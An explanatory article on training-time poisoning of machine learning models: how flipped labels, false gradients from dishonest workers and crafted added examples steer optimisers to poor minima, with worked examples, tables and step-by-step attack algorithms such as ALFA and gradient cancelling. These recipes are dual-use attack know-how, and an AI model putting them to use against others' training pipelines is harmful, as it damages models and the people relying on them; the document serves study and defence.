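# How flipped labels and corrupted gradients lead optimisers to poor minima

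## What the optimiser does and what the adversary may change

Most machine learning models come from an optimiser, a program that adjusts a large set of numbers, a little at a time, until the model makes few errors on a collection of examples. In a training-time attack, the attacker changes some of the examples, some of the messages the optimiser uses to work out its adjustments, or the point from which it starts, but leaves the finished model alone. Ordinary training then produces a model that works badly. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known attack of this kind to 2006, against software that generated signatures of computer worms. What the attacker can achieve depends first on where the optimiser can stop.

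### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A classifier takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) gives the example of a program that decides whether a text is about politics. The program turns the text into a list of numbers x, with one entry for each word of a vocabulary (47,152 words for a standard collection of news stories). It multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and subtracts a threshold τ to get the score h(x) = w·x − τ. A positive score means "politics". Training this linear classifier means choosing the weights w and the threshold τ from examples already labelled y = 1 or y = −1. A neural network passes its weighted sums through a simple non-linear function and on into further layers of weighted sums. The network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest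 in 2012 had about 60 million weights.

The user cares about the misclassification rate, the share of inputs that get the wrong label. An optimiser can do little with that rate directly, because it jumps whenever an example crosses the threshold and is flat in between, with no slope to follow. Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss, a smooth function that is small when predictions are good. A common choice is the logistic loss, which is log(1 + e^(−y·h(x))) for each example. It is close to zero when the score h(x) is large and has the right sign, and roughly the size of the score when the sign is wrong.

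The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a random batch of examples, averages their gradients and steps the other way:

w(t+1) = w(t) − γ · (average gradient over the batch, at w(t))

For the logistic loss, a single example pushes the weights by y·x / (1 + e^(y·h(x))), before averaging and multiplying by the step size γ. The label y is +1 or −1, so a false label reverses the push and also changes its size. If the model classifies an example correctly with a score of 10, the size of the push is about 0.00005 times that of x. Flipping the label makes the push about 22,000 times as large, nearly the full size of x.

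Bottou and colleagues point out that the path SGD takes depends on the random sequence of examples as well as the loss, the starting point and the step sizes. Two runs on the same data can end at different weights even without an adversary.

### Where an optimiser can come to rest

SGD uses only the gradient at the current weights. Apart from noise due to the random batches, it stops at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2019) classifies stationary points by the loss around them. At a local minimum, no nearby point has a lower loss, and at a local maximum, none has a higher loss. Every other stationary point is a saddle point, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A global minimum has the lowest loss anywhere.

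These distinctions hardly matter for a convex loss, because every stationary point of a convex function is a global minimum. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The logistic loss of a linear classifier is convex, but the loss of a neural network is not, and finding its global minimum is in general NP-hard, which means that nobody has an efficient general method. The classical guarantee for gradient descent is only that it reaches a point with a small gradient, which may be a saddle. If ℓ bounds how quickly the gradient can change, gradient descent with step size 1/ℓ reaches a point with a gradient no longer than ε within ℓ(f₀ − f*)/ε² steps, where f₀ is the loss at the start and f* is the lowest possible loss.

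A two-weight example shows how a saddle delays training. The loss u² − v² has a saddle at the origin. With a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent shrinks u by 20% and enlarges v by 20%. If v starts at exactly zero, it stays there and the optimiser converges to the saddle. If v starts at one millionth, it needs about 76 steps to grow to 1, and the loss barely changes for most of that time. Jin and colleagues proved that small random perturbations let gradient descent escape such points, and that the number of steps needed grows only with powers of the logarithm of the number of weights. Without an adversary, then, saddles mostly slow the optimiser rather than trap it. The proof assumes that the gradients are correct apart from random noise, and an adversary may be able to break that assumption.

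### Why a perfect fit need not predict well

A low training loss also doesn't prove that a model is good. Bottou and colleagues give the extreme case of a function that stores every training example with its label and answers arbitrarily on anything else. It has zero training error but has learned nothing about new inputs. Neural networks can come close to this. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes experiments that replaced the labels of training images with random ones and ran SGD with unchanged settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, their error on new images approached 90%, the same as guessing.

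With correct labels, networks of this kind usually predict well, although many other weight settings would fit the same examples equally well and predict badly. An adversary needs only one of these bad fits, even if they are rare. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the data cannot determine which perfect fit training reaches, so some bias in the method must. Researchers dispute whether that bias comes from SGD or from the shape of the network. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated how many of the weight settings that fit all the training images reach each level of test accuracy. They used small networks whose weights were all +1 or −1, with training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. The advantage of gradient training over a randomly chosen perfect fit generally shrank as the training set grew. This suggests that the optimiser's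 path matters most when data are scarce, though the networks were tiny by current standards.

Minimising the surrogate loss also doesn't always minimise the number of errors. Thirteen examples that a classifier gets narrowly wrong, each with y·h(x) = −0.1, add about 9.7 to the logistic loss, while one example that it gets badly wrong, at −10, adds 10.0. Minimising the loss can therefore mean accepting thirteen errors to avoid one. A false label on an otherwise easy example creates this kind of large loss, so an attacker can exploit the effect even when the optimiser works perfectly.

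### Three ways in which training ends badly

The corrupted loss may itself have its minimum at a poor model. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) studies the estimation of an average, one of the simplest learning problems. At each step the estimate θ moves a fraction γ of the way towards the newest data point z, so that θ becomes (1 − γ)θ + γz. If the honest points average 0 and an adversary places 1% of all points at 100, the corrupted loss, which is convex, has its only minimum at 1. The estimate therefore settles around 1, leaving an error that longer training does not remove, known as an error floor. A better optimiser would only reach this minimum faster. Cleaner data would reduce the error, as would a loss or training rule that limits the influence of extreme points.

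When the loss has many minima, the optimiser may reach a poor one even if the data are not corrupted. A bad global minimum fits the training data perfectly but predicts poorly on new data, and experimenters have led SGD to such points. With the same data, a different starting point or a different data order may produce a good model.

Training can also stop at a point that is not a minimum of the clean loss because an adversary has tampered with the steps. If nine of ten machines send a server the gradient g and the tenth sends −9g, the average is zero and the weights do not move, whatever their current values. The tenth machine is a Byzantine worker, meaning one that may send any message. Servers can defend against such workers with a robust aggregator, such as a median in place of the average. A false local minimum is a point that looks like a minimum only because the loss or the gradient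 is corrupted, so the weights would move again if the server received clean gradients.

These cases overlap. The minimum of a loss with flipped labels is usually not a stationary point of the clean loss either, and a false gradient at an early step can push a network towards a genuine but poor minimum. The cases are still worth separating because their remedies differ.

### What the adversary may change, and how much

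| The adversary controls | Out of the adversary's reach | Usual measure of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of chosen examples (label flipping) | The inputs | Share of labels changed |
| Whole examples, by replacement | The size of the data set | Number or share replaced, sometimes with a limit on how far each input may move |
| Extra examples | The honest examples | Extra examples as a share of the enlarged set |
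| Gradients | The honest workers' gradients | Share of workers, or of the gradients in each batch |
| Order of the data | The examples themselves | No count of changed examples applies |
| Starting weights | Data and gradients | No count of changed examples applies |

The corrupted fraction, η, is the share of training labels or examples that the adversary may change. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, express such limits with a cost function. For an adversary restricted to labels, the function assigns 0 to leaving an example alone, 1/η to changing its label and infinity to changing its input, and the average over the data set may not exceed 1. With 1,000 examples and η = 0.01, the adversary can flip at most ten labels.

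The same percentage of corrupted data can give an adversary different powers. Adding 100 examples to 900 clean ones gives the adversary 10% of the set and leaves every clean example in place, whereas replacing 100 examples also removes 100 clean ones. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) splits the budget into the share k of the data that the attacker handles and the share b of those labels that the attacker may flip. An attacker who handles 20% of the data and flips half of those labels has a global budget of k × b = 10%.

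This count of the adversary's changes leaves out the order of the data and the starting weights. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) compute the exact worst case for small models when an adversary may alter up to n examples, but they hold the starting weights and data order fixed, so their certificates cover one random seed. NIST lists control of the source code among the attacker's possible powers, and its example is control of the random number generator, which normally sets both the starting weights and the order.

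### When the adversary acts and what the adversary sees

A static adversary corrupts the data once, before training, and must choose the changes that will do the most harm by the end of the training run. This is hard because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten labels out of a thousand, and testing each would take a separate training run. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, reports that finding the best set of flips is NP-hard. Attackers therefore use heuristics, which can still do far more harm than random flips.

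A dynamic adversary watches training and chooses a new corruption at every step. It only has to decide what to send given the current weights, and it can adjust if the last attempt had little effect. A budget of ten false labels in the data set means the same ten recur throughout training, but a budget of 1% per batch lets the adversary choose whatever false content does the most harm at that step. Bose and colleagues define the budget as a fixed probability that each arriving point is poisoned.

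Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, note that studies of false gradients usually let the attacker recompute at each iteration, while studies of poisoned data usually allowed a single attempt. This difference may explain some of the apparent weakness of poisoned data relative to false gradients, so Bouaziz et al. gave both attackers the same number of attempts.

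Adversaries also differ in what they know. A white-box adversary knows the data, the model and the training settings, while a black-box adversary knows little or nothing about them. An adversary who cannot see the weights can still train a stand-in model on similar data, work out the attack on that model and hope that it carries over to the real one. The attacker in Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments falls between the two, seeing the current weights but not the current batch, and estimates the honest gradient from a separate sample of similar data.

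Hiding the data set from the adversary helps less than one might expect. Blanc and Valiant proved that a learner can cancel the advantage of an adversary who inspects the sample before corrupting it, over one who must commit beforehand, by collecting a larger sample and training on a random part of it. Their bound on the size of this larger sample grows with the fourth power of the original sample size, which for 1,000 examples is a trillion before other factors. The theorem concerns a single round of corruption, so it does not cover an adversary who follows the weights during training.

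A guarantee that holds against an all-seeing adversary also holds against every weaker one with the same budget, but an attack that requires an all-seeing adversary may be impossible for any real attacker to carry out.

### Availability attacks and who could mount them

An availability attack aims to make the whole model useless, with accuracy at or near random guessing, which is 50% on two equally common classes and 10% on CIFAR-10. A backdoor leaves the model working until a chosen trigger appears in the input. In its broader sense, "availability attack" covers any method of making the whole model useless, but *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) reserves the term for perturbations of existing training examples and calls the unrestricted corruption of data "indiscriminate poisoning". Earlier work on these perturbations assumed the attacker could apply them to every training example.

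Such a crude result is hard to hide. NIST observes that availability attacks usually show up in routine accuracy measurements, and that label flipping may need a large share of the data to succeed. Cinà and colleagues remark that a contractor who deliberately trained a useless model would fail the customer's first check. But *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that by the time abnormal test errors appear, the victim has already used the computing power.

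An adversary's most ordinary opportunity to flip labels is paid labelling. A company sends out a fixed set of images, and workers choose a label for each from a fixed list. A dishonest worker can change only the labels on the images they receive, and normally can't see the model. Cinà and colleagues describe a similar attempt made in public, in which extremists uploaded pictures of portable ovens under a false, antisemitic tag to corrupt Google's image search.

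An insider can do more when several organisations train a model together. In federated learning, each participant keeps its own data, computes an update to a shared model and sends only that update to a server, which combines the updates. Participants need the current weights to compute an honest update, so a dishonest participant also receives them each round and can tailor each false update to the current state of the model.

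## Flipping labels in a linear classifier

A dishonest labeller affects the weights indirectly, because a false label changes the gradient every time SGD draws the mislabelled example. For a linear classifier trained on the logistic loss, the size of that change has an exact formula.

### How hard one false label pulls

The algebra is shorter with the two labels written as 1 and 0 and with no threshold, so that the score is w·x. The logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns a score s into a number between 0 and 1, which the model treats as the probability that the label is 1. The loss on an example is −log σ(w·x) if its label is 1 and −log(1 − σ(w·x)) if its label is 0. This is the same logistic loss as before in a different notation. The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the first loss has the gradient −(1 − σ(w·x))x and the second has the gradient σ(w·x)x. One expression covers both:

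gradient for one example = (σ(w·x) − y)x

Changing y from 1 to 0 adds exactly x to this gradient, and changing it from 0 to 1 subtracts exactly x. For example, if the model is undecided, with a score of 0, a flip from 1 to 0 takes the gradient from −x/2 to +x/2. The shift doesn't depend on the weights, so it is just as large when the model is confident. Its size equals the length of the input vector, so in a text classifier that counts words, mislabelling a long article changes the gradient more than mislabelling a short note.

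Because the shift is the same at every setting of the weights, each flip from 1 to 0 adds w·x to the total loss, and each flip from 0 to 1 subtracts it. The attacker can therefore tilt the loss surface but can't change its curvature. The outcome depends only on the signed sum of the flipped inputs, so one false label at x = 10 has the same effect as ten at x = 1.

### Ten false labels against ninety true ones

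A training set has 100 points on a line, 90 at x = 1 and ten at x = 10, all with the true label 1. The model has a single weight w and no intercept, so it classifies every point correctly if w is positive and incorrectly if w is negative. With clean labels, each point at x = 1 contributes (1/2 − 1) × 1 = −1/2 to the derivative of the total loss at w = 0, and each point at x = 10 contributes −5, for a sum of −95. Gradient descent therefore raises w, and keeps raising it ever more slowly, because no finite weight minimises this loss.

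An attacker who flips the labels of the ten far points adds 10 × 10 = 100 to the derivative at zero, which becomes (−90 + 100)/2 = +5. Because the loss is convex, a positive slope at zero puts the minimum at a negative weight, here about −0.018, and the trained model misclassifies all 100 points. If the attacker instead flips nine near labels and one far label, the derivative rises by only 19 and stays negative. Training then settles at a weight of about 1.32, and the model classifies every point correctly.

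| Labels flipped | Derivative at w = 0 | Weight after training | True points misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −95 | Grows without limit | 0 |
| 9 near, 1 far | −76 | 1.32 | 0 |
| 1 near, 9 far | −4 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 10 far | +5 | −0.018 | 100 |
| 90 near | −5 | 0.018 | 0 |

With any ten flips, a positive weight disagrees with ten of the training labels and a negative weight disagrees with ninety. An optimiser that could minimise the misclassification count would therefore always choose a positive weight. Minimising the logistic loss instead gives a negative weight when the ten far labels are false, because the loss grows with the size of a mistake. At w = 1, the ten false labels contribute about 10 each and the near points add another 28, for a total of 128, compared with 69 at w = 0. The problem isn't limited to the logistic loss, and theorists have proved how much accuracy convex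 surrogates can lose in the worst case. Flipping all ninety near labels, as in the last row of the table, leaves the weight positive and so doesn't change the classifier's predictions.

The collapse depends on the model having no intercept and the inputs not being rescaled. With an intercept, the model could put a threshold between 1 and 10, classify everything below it as positive, and get the ninety near points right. If the user first rescaled every input to length 1, a common step before training, all 100 points would influence the fit equally and the attacker would need more than fifty flips. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, whose attack is described below, note that in real data, too, the examples with the longest inputs can dominate the choice of flips if the inputs aren't rescaled.

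### Choosing the flips as a two-level problem

In one dimension the attacker can rank the points by their distance from zero. With hundreds of weights, the flipped inputs pull in different directions, and the attacker has to know how the victim's training will respond to all of them together. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, wrote this down as two nested optimisation problems. A support vector machine is a classifier that minimises the hinge loss V = max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), with labels of 1 and −1, plus a penalty on large weights. The hinge loss is zero once an example has a score of at least 1 on the correct side. If zᵢ = 1 marks a flipped label and zᵢ = 0 an untouched one, the attacker solves:

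- Outer problem: choose z to maximise the sum of V(y, f(x)) over a test set.
- Inner problem: f is the classifier that minimises γ · Σ V(yᵢ(1 − 2zᵢ), f(xᵢ)) + ‖f‖² on the training set.
- Budget: Σ cᵢzᵢ ≤ C, where cᵢ is the cost or risk of flipping label i.

Here γ sets the weight of the training errors against the penalty (it is not the step size of SGD). The problem is NP-hard, but Xiao and colleagues tried brute force. Finding the best 20 flips among 300 labels meant checking more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and they stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation.

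Their practical attack, ALFA, replaces the nested problem with a single search for a relabelled training set that the new classifier fits well but the clean classifier fits badly. A classifier that fits such labels should do badly on the true ones. ALFA keeps two copies of each example, one with each label, and computes the loss of every copy under the clean classifier. It then alternates between training a support vector machine on the chosen copies and using that machine to choose again. Each new choice stays within the budget and favours copies whose loss has fallen furthest from its value under the clean classifier. For speed, ALFA allows fractional choices during the search and rounds them at the end. It typically converged in five to ten rounds and took about three seconds for 300 examples.

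Xiao and colleagues compared ALFA with three simpler rules: flipping labels at random, starting with the examples nearest the decision boundary, and starting with the furthest. They used ten public data sets with balanced classes, and measured the percentage of training labels each rule had to flip before the error on 800 test examples reached 50%. The table gives the results for five of the data sets with 200 training examples. An RBF kernel lets a support vector machine draw a curved boundary by comparing each input with the training examples.

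| Data set | Linear: random | Linear: furthest first | Linear: ALFA | RBF: random | RBF: furthest first | RBF: ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 43.7 | 27.1 | 29.8 | 31.5 | 18.8 | 12.0 |
| covtype | 37.0 | 24.6 | 22.6 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| dna | 42.5 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 40.9 | 31.6 | 17.0 |
| letter | 40.2 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 31.0 | 14.1 | 10.9 |
| satimage | 45.4 | 29.8 | 25.5 | 41.8 | 28.7 | 22.3 |

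Random flips usually had to reach around 40% of the labels to ruin a linear machine, and nearest-first flips often needed more than 70%. ALFA needed the fewest flips on every data set with the RBF kernel, but its advantage with the linear kernel is much less clear than the paper's text suggests. At this training size, furthest-first needed fewer flips than ALFA on four of the ten data sets and the same number on another, and on dna random flipping needed fewer than either. Furthest-first is a crude rule, but its success fits the gradient formula, because an example far from a linear boundary has a large component perpendicular to that boundary, which is the direction that matters.

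Furthest-first pushed the error above 50% on some data sets, and a two-class model that is wrong more often than right becomes useful again if its owner reverses every answer. The model in the ten-flip example was wrong on all 100 points, so reversing its answers would make it right on all of them. ALFA kept the error near 50%, where reversing the answers makes little difference.

The smallest percentages need careful interpretation. On covtype, the RBF machine already misclassified at least 35% of the test examples before any attack, so flipping 2.2% of the labels only had to raise the error from there to 50%. The training sets were also tiny. ALFA needed to flip 1.4% of the labels on covtype with 100 training examples but 3.9% with 300, and the required share rose with training size on most of the other data sets too. These figures therefore don't show what share of labels would have to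 be flipped to ruin a model trained on a million examples.

Defenders later adopted the two-level formulation. In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) trained a support vector machine (SVM) against a simulated attacker. In each round, the attacker ranks the examples by their influence on the boundary and flips a random selection from the top of the list, and the SVM then takes a gradient step on the altered labels. On a synthetic two-dimensional problem with 25% of the labels flipped, the defended SVM reached 76.8% accuracy and an ordinary SVM reached 71.7%. Both had reached about 97% on clean data. On film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, the defended SVM reached 86.4%, against 77.2% for RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on the same task. But an undefended SVM using RoBERTa's features reached 85.8%, so the choice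 of classifier accounts for most of that gap.

### When flips interact

The search is hard even if the attacker wants to change only one prediction. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, asked how few labels an attacker must flip so that some linear classifier fits the altered training set and mislabels a chosen test point. They proved that this problem is NP-complete. Their program instead computes upper and lower bounds on the number of flips. In one example, it found that two flips would allow a classifier to label a handwritten 0 as a 4.

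The two flipped digits allow that classifier, but training won't necessarily find it. For telling 0 from 4, the program's upper bound averaged about 11 flips out of 1,404 labels. When Gupta and colleagues made those flips and retrained, the test point got the attacker's label only 17% of the time. On a set of film-review sentences, where the bound averaged 1,758 flips out of 6,920, the attack worked 99% of the time.

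The problem is hard because the effect of one flip depends on which others the attacker makes. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, use a case in which this dependence disappears. If the penalty on large weights is strong enough, every training example has the same fixed influence on a support vector machine. The score of a new input is then a sum of the training labels, each multiplied by its example's similarity to the new input, so each flip changes the score by a known amount regardless of the others. Making the flips with the largest effect first therefore gives the exact minimum number needed to change the prediction.

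### Choosing the flips one step at a time

Flips also stop interacting if the attacker looks only one gradient step ahead, as in El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025). Let g be the gradient of the clean batch of n examples at the current weights, and G the gradient after the flips. The optimiser steps along −G. The attacker tries to minimise the inner product G·g, because once it is negative, a small step raises the clean loss.

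With labels written as 1 and 0 again, each example the attacker controls contributes (σ(w·xᵢ) − yᵢ)xᵢ/n to G. The first part doesn't depend on the label, so:

G·g = constant − (1/n) · Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·g)

Flipping a label from 1 to 0 changes the objective by +(xᵢ·g)/n, which helps the attacker if xᵢ·g is negative. Flipping from 0 to 1 changes it by −(xᵢ·g)/n, which helps if xᵢ·g is positive. The attacker calculates the change for every label they can flip, then makes the flips in order, starting with the one that lowers the objective most, until the budget runs out or no remaining flip lowers it. Each label has its own term in the sum, so this greedy choice is optimal for that step. In the example with 100 points, g is negative at w = 0 and xᵢ·g is ten times as large for the far points, so the attacker flips those first.

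In a targeted version, the attacker first prepares bad weights w*, for instance by training on digits with every label moved up by one. The attacker then steers the model towards w* by replacing g in the objective with w* − w, the direction from the current weights to w*. The rest of the calculation is unchanged.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested the attack on logistic regression models trained on MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. The attacker recomputed the flips in each of 200 passes through the data, and the labels reverted to their clean values after each pass. Flipping 0.1% of the labels at a time reduced accuracy by 6%. With up to 25% flipped, some models did worse than random guessing. In the ten-class tasks, flipping 5% reduced accuracy by 10% to 19%.

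For comparison, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that flipping 20% of the labels on MNIST lowered logistic regression's accuracy by about 7 percentage points. The accuracy of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, fell by less than one point. The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways for the ratio between their results to mean much, but an attacker who can choose which labels to flip again at every pass has a large advantage. The per-pass budget also understates how many examples such an attacker can affect. Flipping a fresh 0.1% in each of 200 passes can mislabel up to 20% of the examples at some point in training, though never more than 0.1% at once.

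El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also varied the two parts of the budget, k and b. Access to more examples (a larger k) helped the attacker more than being able to flip a larger share of them (a larger b). This follows from the greedy rule. An attacker with 100 flips and access to 1,000 examples can pick the 100 most damaging labels, while one with access to only 100 examples must flip every label to make 100 flips, and some of those flips may help the model. On this evidence, a labelling firm should worry more about someone who can alter a few labels anywhere in the data than about a worker who falsifies a whole small batch.

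These results assume a strong attacker who knows the current weights and gradients and can change the labels again at every pass, whereas a labelling contractor normally delivers labels once. The proof covers logistic regression with a plain average of the gradients, and choosing the best attack at each step need not produce the best attack over a whole training run. Flipping labels also gives the attacker less control than sending false gradients, since a flip can only add or subtract an input that is in the data. However, this restriction also helps the attacker. With rescaled inputs, the average length of the attacker's gradients was within 3% of the honest ones, so a server that rejects unusually long gradients would have accepted them.

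### Flips that average accuracy hides

An attack that ruins the whole model will show up in the first accuracy check, but an attacker can avoid this by flipping labels in only one class. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) describes dishonest participants who relabel examples of one class as another. When 4% of participants did this, the model's recall on the first class (the share of that class's examples it recognises) fell by about 10%. When 10% did, it fell by about 20%. The damage also depended on the dataset. When 30% of participants cheated, recall fell to 19.7% on CIFAR-10 but only to 58.2% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images.

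Errors on a class lower overall accuracy less when the class is rare. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small neural network to recognise vehicles by sound from about 9,600 recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. After Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, the network classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

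Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, weighted by how common the class is. If a class makes up a share β of the test data and accuracy on the other classes is unchanged, misclassifying every example of that class lowers overall accuracy by at most β. For trucks that is 2.7 percentage points, and Dahme argues that differences of this size between training runs are normal. The bound holds for any classifier, linear or not, but the drop could be much larger if the flips also made the network misclassify cars.

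Dahme flipped only 48 of 9,600 labels, but these were roughly 26% of the truck recordings in the training set, which numbered about 182. This makes the experiment less startling. The 87.6% standard was also undemanding, because a program that always answers "car" would score about 84%.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. The clean network reportedly mistook almost no trucks for cars, yet overall accuracy did not fall when the attacked network mistook nearly all of them. Either the clean network was already confusing trucks with something else, or accuracy on other classes improved after the attack. The row for a 2% attack lists 192 flipped truck labels, which is more trucks than the training set contained. Surprisingly, the network mistook nearly all trucks for cars even though about three quarters of the trucks in the training set still had the right label. The 95.7% comes from one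 small network and three random seeds, so it needs replication, but the arithmetic behind the bound doesn't depend on it. Checking the accuracy of each class against clean labels would have exposed the attack at once.

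## Adding data that makes a bad model a minimum

A label flip can only add or subtract an input that the data set already contains. An attacker who contributes whole examples, for instance by publishing images that a company later collects, can choose the inputs too. They can pick a bad model first and then work out which extra examples would make the optimiser stop there.

### The cancelling condition

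Let w be the weights of the chosen bad model, g(clean) the average gradient of the honest examples at w, and g(added) the average gradient of the added examples at the same weights. If the added examples make up a share λ of the final data set, w is a stationary point of the new training loss when

(1 − λ)g(clean) + λg(added) = 0

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) calls a model "poisoning reachable" if some set of added data satisfies this equation. The gradient of the clean data normally moves the weights away from a bad model, so the added data must cancel it. At λ = 1%, the average gradient of the added examples must be 99 times as long as that of the clean ones. The loss function determines whether added examples can produce a gradient that large.

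In least-squares regression, an attacker who adds any positive share of the data can make any target weights a minimum, because the prediction error has no upper limit. The model predicts a number y as w·x, the loss is ½(y − w·x)², and the gradient is (w·x − y)x. Suppose every clean example has x = 1 and y = 1, so that the best weight is 1, and the attacker wants −1. At w = −1 each clean example has a gradient of −2. If the attacker controls 1% of the data, each added example needs a gradient of 198 to cancel this, which x = 1 and y = −199 provides. With 0.1% of the data, the attacker would use y = −1999. When Lu and colleagues ran their attack on two-dimensional regression data, it always reached the target, and the fewer points they added, the further those points lay from the clean ones.

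### The threshold for logistic regression

With labels written as 1 and −1, the gradient of the logistic loss for one example is −yx/(1 + e^(y·w·x)). The inner product of the weights with this gradient is −m/(1 + e^m), where m = y·w·x is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. A bad model gets most clean examples wrong, so m is mostly negative and w·g(clean) is usually positive, which means the clean data push the weights towards zero. The added data have to push the weights outwards, and only examples that the bad model gets right can do that.

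The outward push of one such example, m/(1 + e^m), never exceeds about 0.278, which it reaches at m ≈ 1.28. An example with a smaller m has little component along w. If m is larger, the model is already confident and the loss is almost flat. The attacker therefore needs at least

τ = w·g(clean) / 0.278

added examples for every honest one, or none as a minimum if the inner product is negative. (Here τ is a ratio of examples, not the threshold of a classifier.) If the inner product is 0.1, τ is about 0.36, and the added examples make up 0.36/1.36, or 26%, of the final data set. For two-class linear models, Lu and colleagues proved that a budget of τ is also sufficient, provided the attacker may use any input at all.

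Suppose a one-weight model has 100 honest points at x = 1 with the label 1, and the attacker's target weight is −0.183, which misclassifies all of them. The inner product is 0.1. The attacker can cancel the honest gradient with 36 points at x = 7 labelled −1, and training on all 136 points settles at a weight of about −0.18. A more confident bad model takes more points. For a target of −1, the inner product is 0.73 and the attacker needs about 263 points.

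The threshold limits which weights an attacker can reach, but it doesn't necessarily limit the damage. Shrinking all the weights of a linear classifier by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged but lowers τ. In the one-weight example, a single added point at x = 200 labelled −1 brings the weight to about −0.0055, and the model still gets all 100 honest points wrong. With so few added points, the attacker needs an extreme input, so a cap on the size of inputs is a real obstacle. When Lu and colleagues halved the weights of a target model for MNIST digits, τ fell from 1.15 to 0.54, and the accuracy lost with 3% added data rose from 23 to 44 percentage points.

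### Where the bad model comes from

The attacker also needs a bad model to aim for. Lu and colleagues found theirs through parameter corruption, which changes a trained model's weights directly, without using data. They used a method called GradPC, which follows the gradient to find a harmful change of limited size. In a small convolutional network (one that scans an image with small filters) trained on MNIST, changing the weights by half their original size lowered accuracy by 24.8 points. TGDA, an earlier data attack by the same group, changed the weights by 74% of their size but lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points. Very bad models therefore exist at moderate distances from the clean one, but it was still unclear whether training data could lead to them.

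Larger changes give worse models but also raise τ. Lu and colleagues recommend preparing targets with increasingly large changes and discarding those whose τ exceeds the budget. The attacker then tries to cancel the gradient at each remaining target and keeps the most damaging one where the gradient ends up close to zero.

### Building the added data

The gradient-cancelling algorithm works as follows:

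1. Compute the average clean gradient at the target weights. Neither the weights nor this gradient changes afterwards.
2. Copy a random sample of clean examples, as many as the budget allows.
3. Compute the average gradient of the copies at the target weights, multiply it by the ratio of copies to clean examples, and add the clean gradient.
4. Adjust the inputs of the copies by gradient descent to shorten this sum, leaving their labels alone.
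5. If the inputs must stay in a permitted range, move any value outside it back to the nearest limit. Then return to step 3.

No step requires training a model, so the attack takes much less computation than one that must predict the victim's whole training run. After 1,000 rounds, Lu and colleagues retrained each victim from scratch on the clean and added data together. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, with the number of added examples given as a percentage of the clean ones. ResNets are deep image-recognition networks, and TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

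| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Loss at the target | τ | Cancelling, 3% | Cancelling, 10% | Cancelling, 100% | Cancelling, at τ | TGDA, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35 | 70.87 | 1.15 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 69.66 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04 | 20.03 | 2.48 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 19.05 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13 | 24.78 | 0.98 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 | 1.11 |
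| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95 | 21.69 | 1.29 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 | 5.54 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.65 | 24.77 | 1.08 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 22.79 | 4.42 |

With 3% added data, gradient cancelling lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.73 points, against 5.54 for TGDA. At a budget of τ, the damage to every victim model came within two points of the damage at its target, but that budget requires adding at least about as many examples as the honest set contains. The 3% results are more worrying in practice, because the attack still did between 30% and 63% of the target's damage with a budget far below τ.

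The values of τ in the table are also uncertain, because they come from the two-class formula, while these tasks have ten or 200 classes. The bound that Lu and colleagues proved for many classes is about four times lower for ten classes and eleven times lower for 200, and for neural networks it is only a necessary condition. They reported the two-class value because it predicted their results better. But TGDA had already produced a logistic-regression model for MNIST with one added example per clean one, and the two-class formula gives that model a τ of 2.33. If TGDA's training had converged, the formula can't give the true minimum amount of added data for ten classes.

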